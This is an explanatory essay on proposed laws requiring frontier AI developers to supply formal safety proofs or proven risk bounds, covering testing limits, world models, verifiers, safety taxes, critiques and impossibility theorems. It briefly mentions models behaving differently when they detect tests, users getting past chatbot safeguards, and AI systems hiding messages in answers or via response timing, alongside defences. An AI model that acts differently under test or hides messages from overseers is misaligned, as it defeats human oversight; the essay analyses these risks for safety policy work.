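# Requiring Safety Guarantees from Frontier AI Developers When Verifiable Designs Lag in Capability

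## What a guarantee requirement would ask of developers

A guarantee requirement is a proposed kind of law that would forbid a company to train, release or use certain powerful AI systems until it supplied either a proof that the system stays within stated limits or a proven upper bound on the probability that it causes harm. Both kinds of guarantee hold only under assumptions, which the company would have to state so that outsiders could check them. The idea draws on formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically instead of sampling their behaviour. Engineers can already build some AI systems that allow such proofs, but these verifiable designs are less capable than ordinary ones. People therefore disagree about whether the requirement would make AI safer or would move its development to companies and countries outside the law's reach.

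### Frontier models and the limits of testing

The requirement would apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and to the frontier developers that train them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for models that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. A statute needs a more precise definition, and California adopted one in September 2025 in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). According to the law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the act covers models that produce general output, adapt to many distinct tasks, and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train on broad data, counting later fine-tuning. The amount of computation used in training is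 only an indirect sign of what a model can do.

Developers now judge such models mostly by running sets of standard questions and by hiring people or writing programs to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming). These tests can miss rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a typical evaluation contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. A failure with a probability of one in a million will probably not appear in a test of a thousand queries, but it will appear about once a day in a service that handles a million queries a day.

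*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test can miss when it asks each question only once. The study put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them, without using any tricks to get round that training. Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These are small models, so the rates do not carry over to frontier systems, but the mechanism does. Language models pick their words partly at random, so a refusal on the first try is weak evidence that a model will refuse on every later try.

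If a model fails with probability p on each query, the chance of n answers in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% only when n reaches about 3/p. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is under one in a billion, a tester therefore needs about three billion queries without a failure. Long before large language models existed, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked through the same problem for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed a failure probability of 10^-9 per ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours, so testers running ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years on average for the first failure.

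Language models are easier to test than flight computers in one respect, because a developer can run many copies at once. Statistical methods can also estimate risk across more queries than a developer has tested. Jones and colleagues extrapolated from the riskiest queries in a small sample to the riskiest in a much larger one. When they used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The large number of queries is therefore probably not the decisive objection to testing.

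The more serious problem is that all these calculations assume test queries resemble later ones. More tests of the same kind would not fix this, because attackers look for inputs that nobody tested and the model itself may behave differently under test. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

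### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative that makes the assumptions explicit and proves results from them. The paper, whose seventeen authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gives the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of projects that share three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier is a procedure that uses the world model to check whether the system meets the specification, and issues a certificate that others can check.

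Their Definition 3.1 counts an AI system as guaranteed safe if these components together give it a quantitative safety guarantee and meet three conditions:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
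3. The world model covers every potential future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution.

As a small example, suppose an AI controller heats a tank of liquid. Once a minute, it reads a thermometer and switches the heater on or off for the next minute. The specification is that the liquid stays below 90 °C at all times. The world model consists of three facts about the equipment: the thermometer is wrong by at most 1 degree, a minute of heating raises the temperature by at most 3 degrees, and the temperature does not rise while the heater is off. The controller heats only when the reading is 85 °C or lower.

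The certificate is a short proof. Suppose the liquid starts cold and is now at or below 89 °C. If the controller heats, the reading was at most 85, so the true temperature was at most 86, and after a minute of heating it is at most 89. If the controller does not heat, the temperature cannot rise, so it stays at or below 89. The same reasoning applies to every following minute, so the liquid never passes 89 °C, however long the system runs. Anyone can check this proof without watching the tank. The world model is conservative, as the third condition of the definition requires, because it assumes the worst heating rate and the worst thermometer error together.

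Dalrymple and colleagues state the same structure formally. A policy π maps the history of observations and actions to a choice of action (here, thermometer readings to heater settings). A world model m maps each state and action to a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every pair of policy and world model. For the tank, this could be the lowest probability, over everything the world model allows, that the liquid stays below 90 °C. The verifier V computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result V(π, m) lies in a permissible set. A regulator might have accepted anything above 0.999999 for the tank, and the verifier returns exactly 1.

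The proof does not depend on how the controller reaches its decisions. The controller could be a neural network that nobody understands, provided that a simple gate between the network and the heater blocks every "on" command when the reading exceeds 85. This flexibility is a large part of the proposal's appeal. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how developers produce the core AI system, and they accept both checks made in advance and checks on each output during operation.

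The proof does depend on the world model, which may not match the real tank. The thermometer may stick, or a chemical reaction in the liquid may add heat. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple correction. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a specification proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million per minute, then even with a flawless proof, the guaranteed probability that the tank meets its specification falls to about 96% over thirty days and about 59% over a year. They suggest that operators watch for signs that the world model has failed, keep a trustworthy backup controller ready, and verify the system for limited periods, after which it must qualify again or shut down.

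### From an estimate to a proof

The word "guarantee" covers assurances of different strengths. The weakest that Dalrymple and colleagues accept is an estimate of the risk that converges on the true value as the verifier uses more computation. For the tank, an engineer could simulate the world model with random disturbances and count how often the liquid overheats. The estimate improves with more runs, but the engineer never knows how far off it still is.

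Angell and colleagues give a real example of such convergence. To estimate how often a model answers a query harmfully, they sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful answers far more often. They then weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. The average of the weighted results converges on the true rate, and it matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method still falls short of guaranteed safe AI because it has no world model. It measures what text the model produces and how an automated judge grades that text, but not the text's effects.

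A proven probability bound is stronger. Suppose that in any given minute, the tank's thermometer has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of erring by more than 1 degree. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the chance of a bad reading in that time is at most 43,200 in a billion, or about one in 23,000. If there is no bad reading, the earlier proof applies. So if the assumptions hold, the probability of overheating in a month is also at most about one in 23,000. The strongest form is a yes-or-no proof like the original one, which rules out overheating altogether within the world model.

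Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0, no quantitative assurance, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ordinary tests and red-teaming fall at levels 1 to 5. Convergence in the limit begins at level 6, and a level 8 verifier also provides a measure of how much remains uncovered after a finite time. Proven bounds and proofs start at level 9. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher, yet their Definition 3.1 also accepts a guarantee that holds only in the limit. A legislature that copied the definition would let a developer file an estimate whose error was unknown at filing. If the law is meant to settle whether a system may be deployed now, "guarantee" has to mean a proof or a proven bound.

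### Who carries the burden of proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is mostly about engineering, but its introduction also makes a policy argument. Dalrymple and colleagues note that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must pass rigorous safety certification, and that some AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical. They conclude that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety guarantees, with evidence that justifies high confidence that the system is safe. Society could then set the level of safety it wants, for instance as a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of a given size. The paper does not specify where the threshold lies or who would enforce it, and it treats tests and red-teaming as useful parts of a wider portfolio. A legislature would turn the paper's principle into a guarantee requirement by attaching a prohibition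 to it.

Existing California law requires much less than a guarantee. SB 53 requires the largest developers to produce safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, as Brookings explains in *What is California’s AI safety law*. A developer can meet all of these duties without proving anything about a model. A safety case falls between the two. Feakins, Habli and Morgan describe it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and the aerospace and nuclear industries have long used such arguments. A safety case may rest on a proof, test results or expert judgement, but a guarantee requirement would narrow that choice.

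Tegmark and Omohundro, two of the same authors, had earlier taken a stronger position in *Provably safe systems* (2023), arguing that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas. They compared their policy to drug approval, in which a company must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration before it sells a medicine. Enforcement would be automatic because the law would require makers of powerful hardware to build it so that it cannot run code without an attached proof of compliance. They regarded passing evaluations as necessary but not sufficient.

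Their case for "only" starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. They reason that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, and a sufficiently powerful adversary may find it. This is a good argument about a formal description of a machine, but it does not show that anyone can find the proof in reasonable time. It also leaves open whether the description fits the physical machine, which was the weak point of the tank as well.

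The two papers also differ on the role of neural networks. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a neural network to remain at the core of a verified system. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that powerful deployed systems would generally not be neural networks. In their proposal, AI would use a network to learn a skill, and other tools would then extract the skill as ordinary code that a verifier can handle. They saw no reason to expect a loss of performance, because in their view a network's advantage ends once it has learned the skill. They conceded that an AI might need human-level general intelligence before it could turn its own knowledge into code, in which case the method could arrive too late.

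### The safety tax

That expectation of no loss matters because the usual objection to any safety measure is what developers lose by adopting it. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines the "alignment tax", or safety tax, as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned (acting as people intend) rather than leaving it unaligned. For a guarantee requirement, the comparison is between a system with a guarantee and the best system the developer could have built without one.

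Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the tax into three forms. A performance tax is a loss of capability. Leike proposes to measure it by the extra computation a safer model needs to match a less safe one. If the safer model must produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. A development tax is the added expense of staff time, computing and data. A time-to-deployment tax is delay. Leike recalls that turning the language model GPT-3 into an assistant that follows instructions took about nine months the first time, and that a later team could have done it in three because much of the code and data already existed.

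Even for the tank, a guarantee slightly reduces performance and delays operation. The controller is not allowed to heat at a reading of 87 °C, although heating would often be safe there, so the process runs cooler than it could. The plant also opens later because somebody must first measure the heater and write the proof. These effects are harder to measure for a frontier model, and estimates of how much capability developers would lose by using a verifiable design vary widely.

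Which form of disadvantage hurts most depends on the kind of competition. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) draws a matching distinction between performance, cost and date. If the first project to reach some level of capability gains a lasting advantage, a system that is twice as good at half the price still loses if it arrives a hundred days late. In a slowly growing market, the same delay hardly matters, but a small permanent gap in quality or price does.

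Dalrymple and colleagues expect the tax to shrink over time. Developers have to pay for thorough tests again with every new model, whereas specifications and verification tools, once built, could serve many models at a low marginal cost. This seems plausible for a thermometer and a heater, which stay the same from year to year, but it is less obviously true of a model whose abilities, and therefore possible effects on the world, grow with each generation.

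### The argument in four premises

The case for a guarantee requirement can now be set out in steps. Its conclusion is that the law would make AI safer than it would otherwise be, and it needs four premises:

1. Guarantees are possible for the systems that the law covers.
2. Their safety tax is small enough to bear, or it falls on all competitors alike.
3. Leakage, the movement of unverified development or use to places and people the law does not reach, stays limited.
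4. The law covers the uses where the danger lies.

If guarantees are impossible, the requirement amounts to a ban on the systems it covers, and a ban needs a different defence. Whether guarantees are feasible is disputed. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds examines three reasons for promoting formal verification and finds none sufficient. The field's ambitions have also shifted. Dalrymple led a programme called Safeguarded AI at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and ARIA (2025) reports that the programme's tooling work has moved from the control of physical systems towards a broader kit for mathematical assurance, including software and hardware verification. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency attributes the change to the rapid advance of frontier AI and says the programme will now demonstrate its tools in cybersecurity.

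The fourth premise bears on an older dispute over whether law should regulate AI models or their uses, which Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) treat as central to frontier AI policy. A guarantee about a power-grid controller would not stop a chatbot from helping someone make a poison, and a guarantee about the chatbot would have to cover almost everything people might do with its answers.

Competitiveness bears on the second premise, and both sides treat it as a question whose answer would change their conclusion. If the safety tax is heavy and only law-abiding developers bear it, customers have reason to buy the unverified product, and proofs protect only the few who buy the verified one. Proponents largely accept this. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a high safety tax reduces the value of a safety method, and they promise systems that stay competitive with unverified ones. If the tax is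 close to zero, developers would have little reason to move abroad or evade the law. Critics who oppose the requirement because they expect developers to do so would lose their main objection, though they could still doubt that the guarantees are feasible.

How much government must do depends on the size of the alignment tax. A small tax helps even without a law, because developers may accept it voluntarily. A large tax is tolerable only under a rule that binds every competitor. Leike judges that companies in a highly competitive market cannot take on significant alignment taxes unless someone enforces universal standards. But such a rule may not reach every developer, and the larger the tax, the more a developer gains by staying outside it. To address this, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed building the enforcement into chips, so that even a freely downloadable model could not run without its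 proof. For anyone who thinks such hardware unlikely to arrive in time, the size of the tax also determines how much development to expect outside the rule.

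## Whether guarantees can be given for general-purpose models

The case for requiring guarantees fails if general-purpose models cannot have them. Andrew Dickson, Zac Hatfield-Dodds and the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich doubt on practical grounds that useful guarantees are possible, and several other authors offer theorems meant to show that they are not. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and now directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, answered the practical objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann argues only that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it will succeed. A legislature would need stronger evidence before making guarantees compulsory.

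### Proofs about a model of the world

Dickson's main objection is that a proof can only concern a simplified and uncertain description of the world. Dickson cites the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the code would not make the onboard software fail, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. A defective transistor could still have stopped the program.

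Ammann accepts that guarantees hold only for a model and that every model is imperfect, but replies that a model can be vague and still be true. For example, a model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees is correct whenever the real temperature stays below 50. A model is a sound over-approximation if the range of possibilities it allows always includes what really happens, even if it also includes things that never happen. Anything proved for the whole range then holds in reality too.

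The heated tank's world model was sound in this sense. It allowed up to 3 degrees of heating a minute, so the proof holds whether the true figure is 1.2 or 2.9. Bounds on probabilities work the same way. The tank's monthly risk of about one in 23,000 was calculated from a maximum chance of a bad thermometer reading, so it remains a correct upper bound if the true chance is lower or varies from minute to minute below that maximum. Ammann gives the example of a guarantee that one part of a system has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15 °C while it operates.

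A guarantee therefore does not need an exact model, but someone still has to establish each limit, which takes measurements and knowledge of the equipment. A wider range makes the assumption safer but the guarantee weaker, and a model that allows anything to happen is sound but proves nothing. Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on Ammann's essay, called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can avoid proving nothing. That is too strong for heaters and thermometers, where engineers know useful limits, but the objection is more serious in biology.

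Tegmark and Omohundro proposed requiring a proof of safety for anything a DNA synthesis machine makes. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds estimated that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Ammann replies that a useful check could show that a virus cannot infect people without predicting the course of an illness. It would be enough to show that no pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in. Because this check over-approximates the danger, it would wrongly reject some helpful gene therapies. Ammann concedes that the wider defence system built on it is beyond current capabilities. The check would also not cover sequences that cause harm in other ways.

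Omohundro, also commenting on the essay, described a much simpler demand. A biosafety board would make the biological judgements by listing the permitted sequences, and the machine would have to come with a proof that it makes nothing else. This looks feasible because comparing a sequence with a list is easy, although the machine would also have to resist physical tampering. The same approach is available wherever it is easier to list what is allowed than to model everything that might do harm.

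Dickson also objected that advocates promise failure rates of 0% for complex systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe answered that the safety specification may itself include probabilities of harm, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* supports this reply. But a bound on the probability of harm is only useful if it is low enough for the harm in question. A 1% chance may be tolerable for an overheated component but is not for the release of a dangerous virus.

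### Missing data and the wrong machine

Even someone who knew all the relevant laws of nature would need measurements of the starting state to predict anything, and Dickson argues that nobody has those measurements for most serious AI threats. Ammann replies that complete data matter much less for a model that only sets limits on what can happen than for one that predicts one exact future. The tank's operators, for example, needed to know its temperature to within one degree, but they didn't need to know how the liquid inside was moving.

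Ammann's other example is weaker. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation, where the hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. An approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that this approximation has no certified error bound, so the example shows that a crude model can be useful but not that it can support a proof.

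Dickson next asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof, since it might have a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor. Ammann proposes using cryptographic authentication, supported by special hardware, to bind the certificate to a particular system. A digital signature can show that a file is the one the verifier checked, but not that the chip runs it faithfully, and Ammann agrees that people would also have to trust the hardware. A customer who reaches a model over the internet cannot check any of this. These problems don't rule out guarantees, but a regulator would need access to the machines as well as the paperwork.

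### Moving the problem into the world model

The participants disagree less than they appear to. Hatfield-Dodds argues that the parameters of large neural networks are intractable to reason about, because even a model with a few billion of them is far too large for verification tools. Ammann largely agrees, and Omohundro agrees at least for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, although researchers have proved limits on the behaviour of simpler networks. Ammann and Omohundro would both place the guarantee outside the network. In Omohundro's version, the AI system must submit a solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification, and a gatekeeper program checks the proof before the solution can affect anything. Checking the proof takes little computation, even if finding it was hard.

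So even by the proponents' account, a law that demanded a proof about a frontier model's inner workings would be a ban. The disagreement is about what the gatekeeper can check. Hatfield-Dodds argues that the three-part architecture only moves the problem, because the developer must now convince everyone that the world model matches reality. *Formal Verification is Overrated* suggests direct threat modelling instead, in which people list the dangers that concern them and explain why each would or would not be a problem.

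Ammann replies that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the real world, and that this one requires them to be written down where others can audit them. This is an advantage, but its value depends on the assumptions. In the tank example, whether an opaque network would ever overheat the liquid was reduced to three questions about a heater and a thermometer, which a technician can answer. Asking whether a chatbot will ever cause harm becomes asking how any reader might use any text, which is no easier to answer. Threat modelling has its own limits, since a list of foreseen dangers does not bound the total risk. However, the builder of a world model also needs such a list to decide which effects to include.

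Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded by Ammann's essay and replied that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when defending the work's feasibility but the urgent need to control near-future AI when defending its importance. This complaint about scope is fair, and it matters more for a statute than for a research programme, because a statute has to specify which systems it covers. Hatfield-Dodds also thought that monitoring a system in operation would be pointless if one really had a guarantee, but overlooked that the guarantee is conditional on the world model.

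The reply also dismissed the proposal as "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair less than a year after the paper appeared. ARIA had planned to fund a general-purpose workflow for building such systems but has since cancelled that part of the programme. It explains that it would probably have selected no team, and that it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon by default. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence that the method fails, but it also means that the programme has not produced the demonstration the reply asked for.

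### Open environments and the fallback controller

Dietterich has written that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a proof would require the system to measure perfectly what it does not know. An open world is one in which new kinds of objects and events keep appearing. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025) explains that learning theory provides statistical guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If a system is used mostly in situations that the training data covered poorly, its errors can be arbitrarily large.

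A system could stop when it detects an unfamiliar input, but no known method is certain to detect them all. Dietterich gives the example of a neural network trained to classify images from six of the ten categories in a standard dataset. The network learned to separate the six categories into clusters. Most images from the other four stayed near the centre of its internal space, but many landed inside the clusters for known objects, where nothing marked them as new. Dietterich expects networks trained on far more varied data to do better, but cannot promise that they will detect every unfamiliar input.

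Ammann replies that a proof need not cover every meaning of safety. It can specify which states the system must avoid and rely on a backup controller to keep the system out of them. In this design, known as the black-box simplex architecture, an advanced controller normally runs the system and a simpler baseline controller can take over. The verifier only has to check that the system remains recoverable, meaning that the baseline controller could still bring it to safety, rather than prove that the advanced controller always behaves well.

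Suppose an AI system drives a car along a track towards a wall 30 metres away, at 10 metres per second. The baseline controller only brakes, and the brakes reduce the speed by at least 5 metres per second every second. From speed v, the baseline controller therefore stops the car within v²/10 metres.

1. The AI system asks to speed up to 12 metres per second over the next second. The car would cover 11 metres, leaving 19, and would need 14.4 to stop. The state is recoverable, so the verifier allows the command.
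2. The AI system then asks for 14 metres per second. The car would cover 13 metres, leaving 6, and would need 19.6 to stop. The verifier refuses, and the baseline controller brakes at once.
3. The car stops after at most 14.4 metres, at least 4.6 metres short of the wall.

Each check covers only the next second and the braking that would follow, yet the car never hits the wall, however long it drives or however badly the AI system behaves. Ammann suggests verifying at least two steps ahead to leave time for the switch. A short guarantee is enough if the system can return to safety whenever it fails to obtain the next one. This answers another of Dickson's objections, that guarantees will at best cover short periods.

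The design does not fully answer Dietterich's objection, because the calculation needs the distance to the wall. The proof holds if a laser measures that distance with a known maximum error. But a neural network that has to find obstacles in a camera image may miss a novel one, such as Dietterich's example of a rider on a one-wheeled electric board. If the network reports a clear road, the verifier will approve an action that causes a collision. The guarantee therefore depends on the sensors and the range of obstacles in the world model, so it works on a closed track but becomes doubtful on a city street.

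### Why chatbots are a poor fit

Ammann does not think guaranteed safe AI is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety seems intractable. The approach is also poorly suited to problems that depend on what particular people will do. It suits domains that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as electrical grid control.

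A fallback controller would not help much with chatbots either, and they are the most familiar use of frontier models. A car can return to a safe state by braking. The obvious safe action for a chatbot is to stop responding, but that does not undo an answer someone has already read, such as instructions for making a poison. The verifier would have to judge every answer before the user saw it, which would require a definition of harmful text and some model of readers.

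The same models could still work inside a system with much more restricted outputs. Ammann is concerned with AI systems that might manipulate the people who read their answers, or hide dangerous content in solutions that look correct. The proposed remedy is to accept an answer only with proof that it is correct and that no other correct answer exists. If an operator asks for the prime factors of a number in ascending order, there is only one right answer, so the model cannot hide a message in its phrasing. It can only answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information.

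Twenty such questions would still allow 2^20, or about a million, different patterns of answering and declining. One commenter therefore suggested that operators would have to limit the number of questions, and added that the time the model takes to answer could also convey information. Where requiring a unique answer is impractical, Ammann would instead limit how much information the model's choice of answer can carry. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work could be done under restrictions like these. That question is more about how much usefulness would be lost than about whether a guarantee is possible, but it shows how far such a guarantee is from one for an ordinary assistant.

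### What the impossibility theorems prove

Better science might eventually overcome the practical objections, but several theorems seem to show that it can't make a guarantee feasible for every system. The oldest, published by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, covers any property of a program's behavior, as opposed to its code, that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

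The reason is the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any harmless program P, we could write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe exactly when P stops, so a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues used this reasoning to argue that nobody can ensure the safety of a superintelligent machine. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge disagreed in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Rice's theorem is about a checker that must handle every program, but a developer needs a proof about only one program and can write that program so that the proof is easy to find. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure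 can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues also assumed that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs as part of its work, but CSER replied that engineers could in principle build it not to. CSER also warned that a program can be predictable in principle but too complex for anyone to predict in practice.

Another advantage a regulator has over the imaginary checker is that it does not have to decide every case. It can choose to certify only programs that come with a valid proof. It will then reject some safe programs whose developers found no proof, and Rice's theorem implies that no regulator could avoid all such rejections. Under a law that puts the burden of proof on developers, these rejections are a drawback of the rule but do not make it incoherent.

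*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the broadest claim, that verifiably safe general AI is structurally impossible. Its central result is that no verifier for sufficiently expressive systems can meet three conditions at once: never certifying an unsafe system, certifying every safe one, and finishing in a reasonable time. The regulator just described has already given up certifying every safe system. Gumbau Mezquita recognises this option but notes that an AI system required to prove its actions safe cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long.

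Real computers are finite, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search could establish whether a guarantee holds for any one fixed machine. He uses a theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot to show that no algorithm can do this for all possible finite machines. Exhaustive search is of little practical use for an opaque language model, because a model that reads prompts of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^500 possible prompts. A usable guarantee therefore requires a system with enough structure for a short proof.

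Gumbau Mezquita then turns to systems that modify themselves, and proves that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether the next modification will preserve a safety property. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can be permanently certified, which is too strong. If the neural network that controls the tank retrains itself every night while the gate between the network and the heater stays fixed, the system's behaviour changes, but the proof still holds because it never depended on the network. Gumbau Mezquita allows for something similar elsewhere in the paper, noting that the theorem may not apply if the permitted modifications come from a small fixed set, though the system then loses some capacity to improve itself.

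Another of the paper's theorems strengthens the case for proofs. It applies to any verifier that checks a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs and approves the system if all of that behaviour is correct. For every such verifier, there is a system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on others, so testing cannot guarantee good behaviour on all inputs. A proof is not subject to this limit because, as with the tank, it is based on the structure of the system.

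*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that, under strict definitions, no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence all at once. A safe system never makes a false claim, though it may say "don't know". A trusted system is assumed to be safe by people. A system counts as artificial general intelligence if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

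In its simplest form, the proof takes a system A that judges whether programs always stop, and a program G that runs A on G itself. If A's verdict is that G always stops, G runs forever. Otherwise, G stops at once. A safe system cannot return the verdict that G always stops, because G would then run forever and the verdict would be false. Without that verdict, G always stops. Anyone who trusts A to be safe can follow this argument and reach the right answer, which A can never give.

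The theorem assumes the system is safe and derives a limit on what it can do. It therefore doesn't rule out a system that has a guarantee and outperforms people at almost everything except questions about programs built from its own verdicts. It also defines safety by the absence of false claims rather than of harmful effects. Panigrahy and Sharan note that practical deployments could rely on looser definitions, but they extend the result to systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers.

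*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that checking safety takes too long even where it is possible in principle. The proof turns a logical formula with many true-or-false variables into an AI policy that acts unsafely on exactly those inputs that make the formula false, so the policy is safe only if the formula is true for every input. This verification problem is coNP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Trying every input is impractical because a formula with 300 variables has more possible inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe.

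This result also concerns the hardest cases among all policies, and Yao acknowledges that engineers have successfully verified hardware and software for decades. Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that a capable AI system will search for them. That is a good reason to demand proofs that cover the worst possible input, but it doesn't show that the verifier must be able to handle the worst possible program. Engineers can design a system to be easy to verify, as one did with the tank's gate, so that the proof takes only a few lines.

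Yao also claims that safe settings of a neural network have measure zero, meaning that a random choice of parameters would have no chance of hitting one. The proof sketch relies on the boundary between safe and unsafe settings being infinitely thin, but such a boundary can have a large region on either side, just as an island has area although its coastline has none. Yao's experiment also fits the claim badly, since 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies (0.372%) fell below the chosen risk threshold of 1%. Safe policies may well be rare, but developers do not look for them by choosing parameters at random. Yao ultimately accepts that formal guarantees remain possible for systems with deliberately limited capability.

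### What a law could coherently demand today

A law cannot coherently require proof that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, or a proven figure for the risk of harm in open conversation. Developers lack the formal definition of harmful text and the sound model of readers needed to derive that figure. A law also cannot coherently require permanent certification of a system that is free to rewrite all of its own parts, or a monitor that is certain to notice every unfamiliar situation.

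Developers could be required to provide proofs about the software around a model. Ammann points to seL4, a fully verified core for an operating system, and to an American military research programme that showed how formal methods can eliminate exploitable bugs. If an AI agent handles payments, its developer could prove that no transfer above 1,000 dollars goes out without a human signature, whatever the model produces. The proof would cover only a small piece of code, and a series of permitted transfers could still defraud somebody.

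A law could also require bounds on physical behaviour where engineers know the limits of the equipment. The developer would file the world model, the evidence for each limit, and a description of the fallback controller and the safe state it returns to. The law would need to specify the period each bound covers, because a low error rate per decision can still permit frequent failures. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second with an error rate of one in a billion would fail about once every 11.6 days.

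Changes to the certified parts would require a new certificate before the new version runs. Gumbau Mezquita points out that a system is uncertified if it runs while the verifier is still checking it, so the old version or the fallback controller would have to run in the meantime. Certificates should also expire, because a system's surroundings change even when the system does not. Dietterich treats safety as something organisations maintain by investigating anomalies and near misses, and lists budget cuts and staff reductions among the things that erode it. A regulator could make renewal depend on the records of those investigations.

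Under rules like these, a developer could supply a frontier model as a component of a certified controller without proving anything about the model itself. If the law required a guarantee against harm for every use, the developer could not offer the same model as a chatbot.

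## How much capability a verifiable design gives up

Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their approach could plausibly deliver guarantees while the resulting systems stayed competitive with ordinary ones. In a consensus on research priorities that followed a May 2026 meeting in Singapore, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries described methods for quantitative guarantees as neither common nor practical for frontier systems. They added that current techniques cannot support strong assurances about how these systems behave, although further work may change this. The two statements are compatible because the first is a forecast. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, also sat on the Singapore group's steering committee.

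Whether the forecast is realistic depends on how large the safety tax is and what could reduce it. Researchers have measured the tax for only a few kinds of verifiable design, and the results are hard to compare because some designs lose accuracy while others need more computation. The designs also guarantee different properties, so a low tax may only mean that the guarantee is weak.

### Which costs reuse can reduce

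Dalrymple and colleagues expect the extra cost of verifiable designs to fall because many models could share the same specifications and tools. Ammann makes the same argument about world models in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, and adds that lower costs would give developers less reason to evade safety measures.

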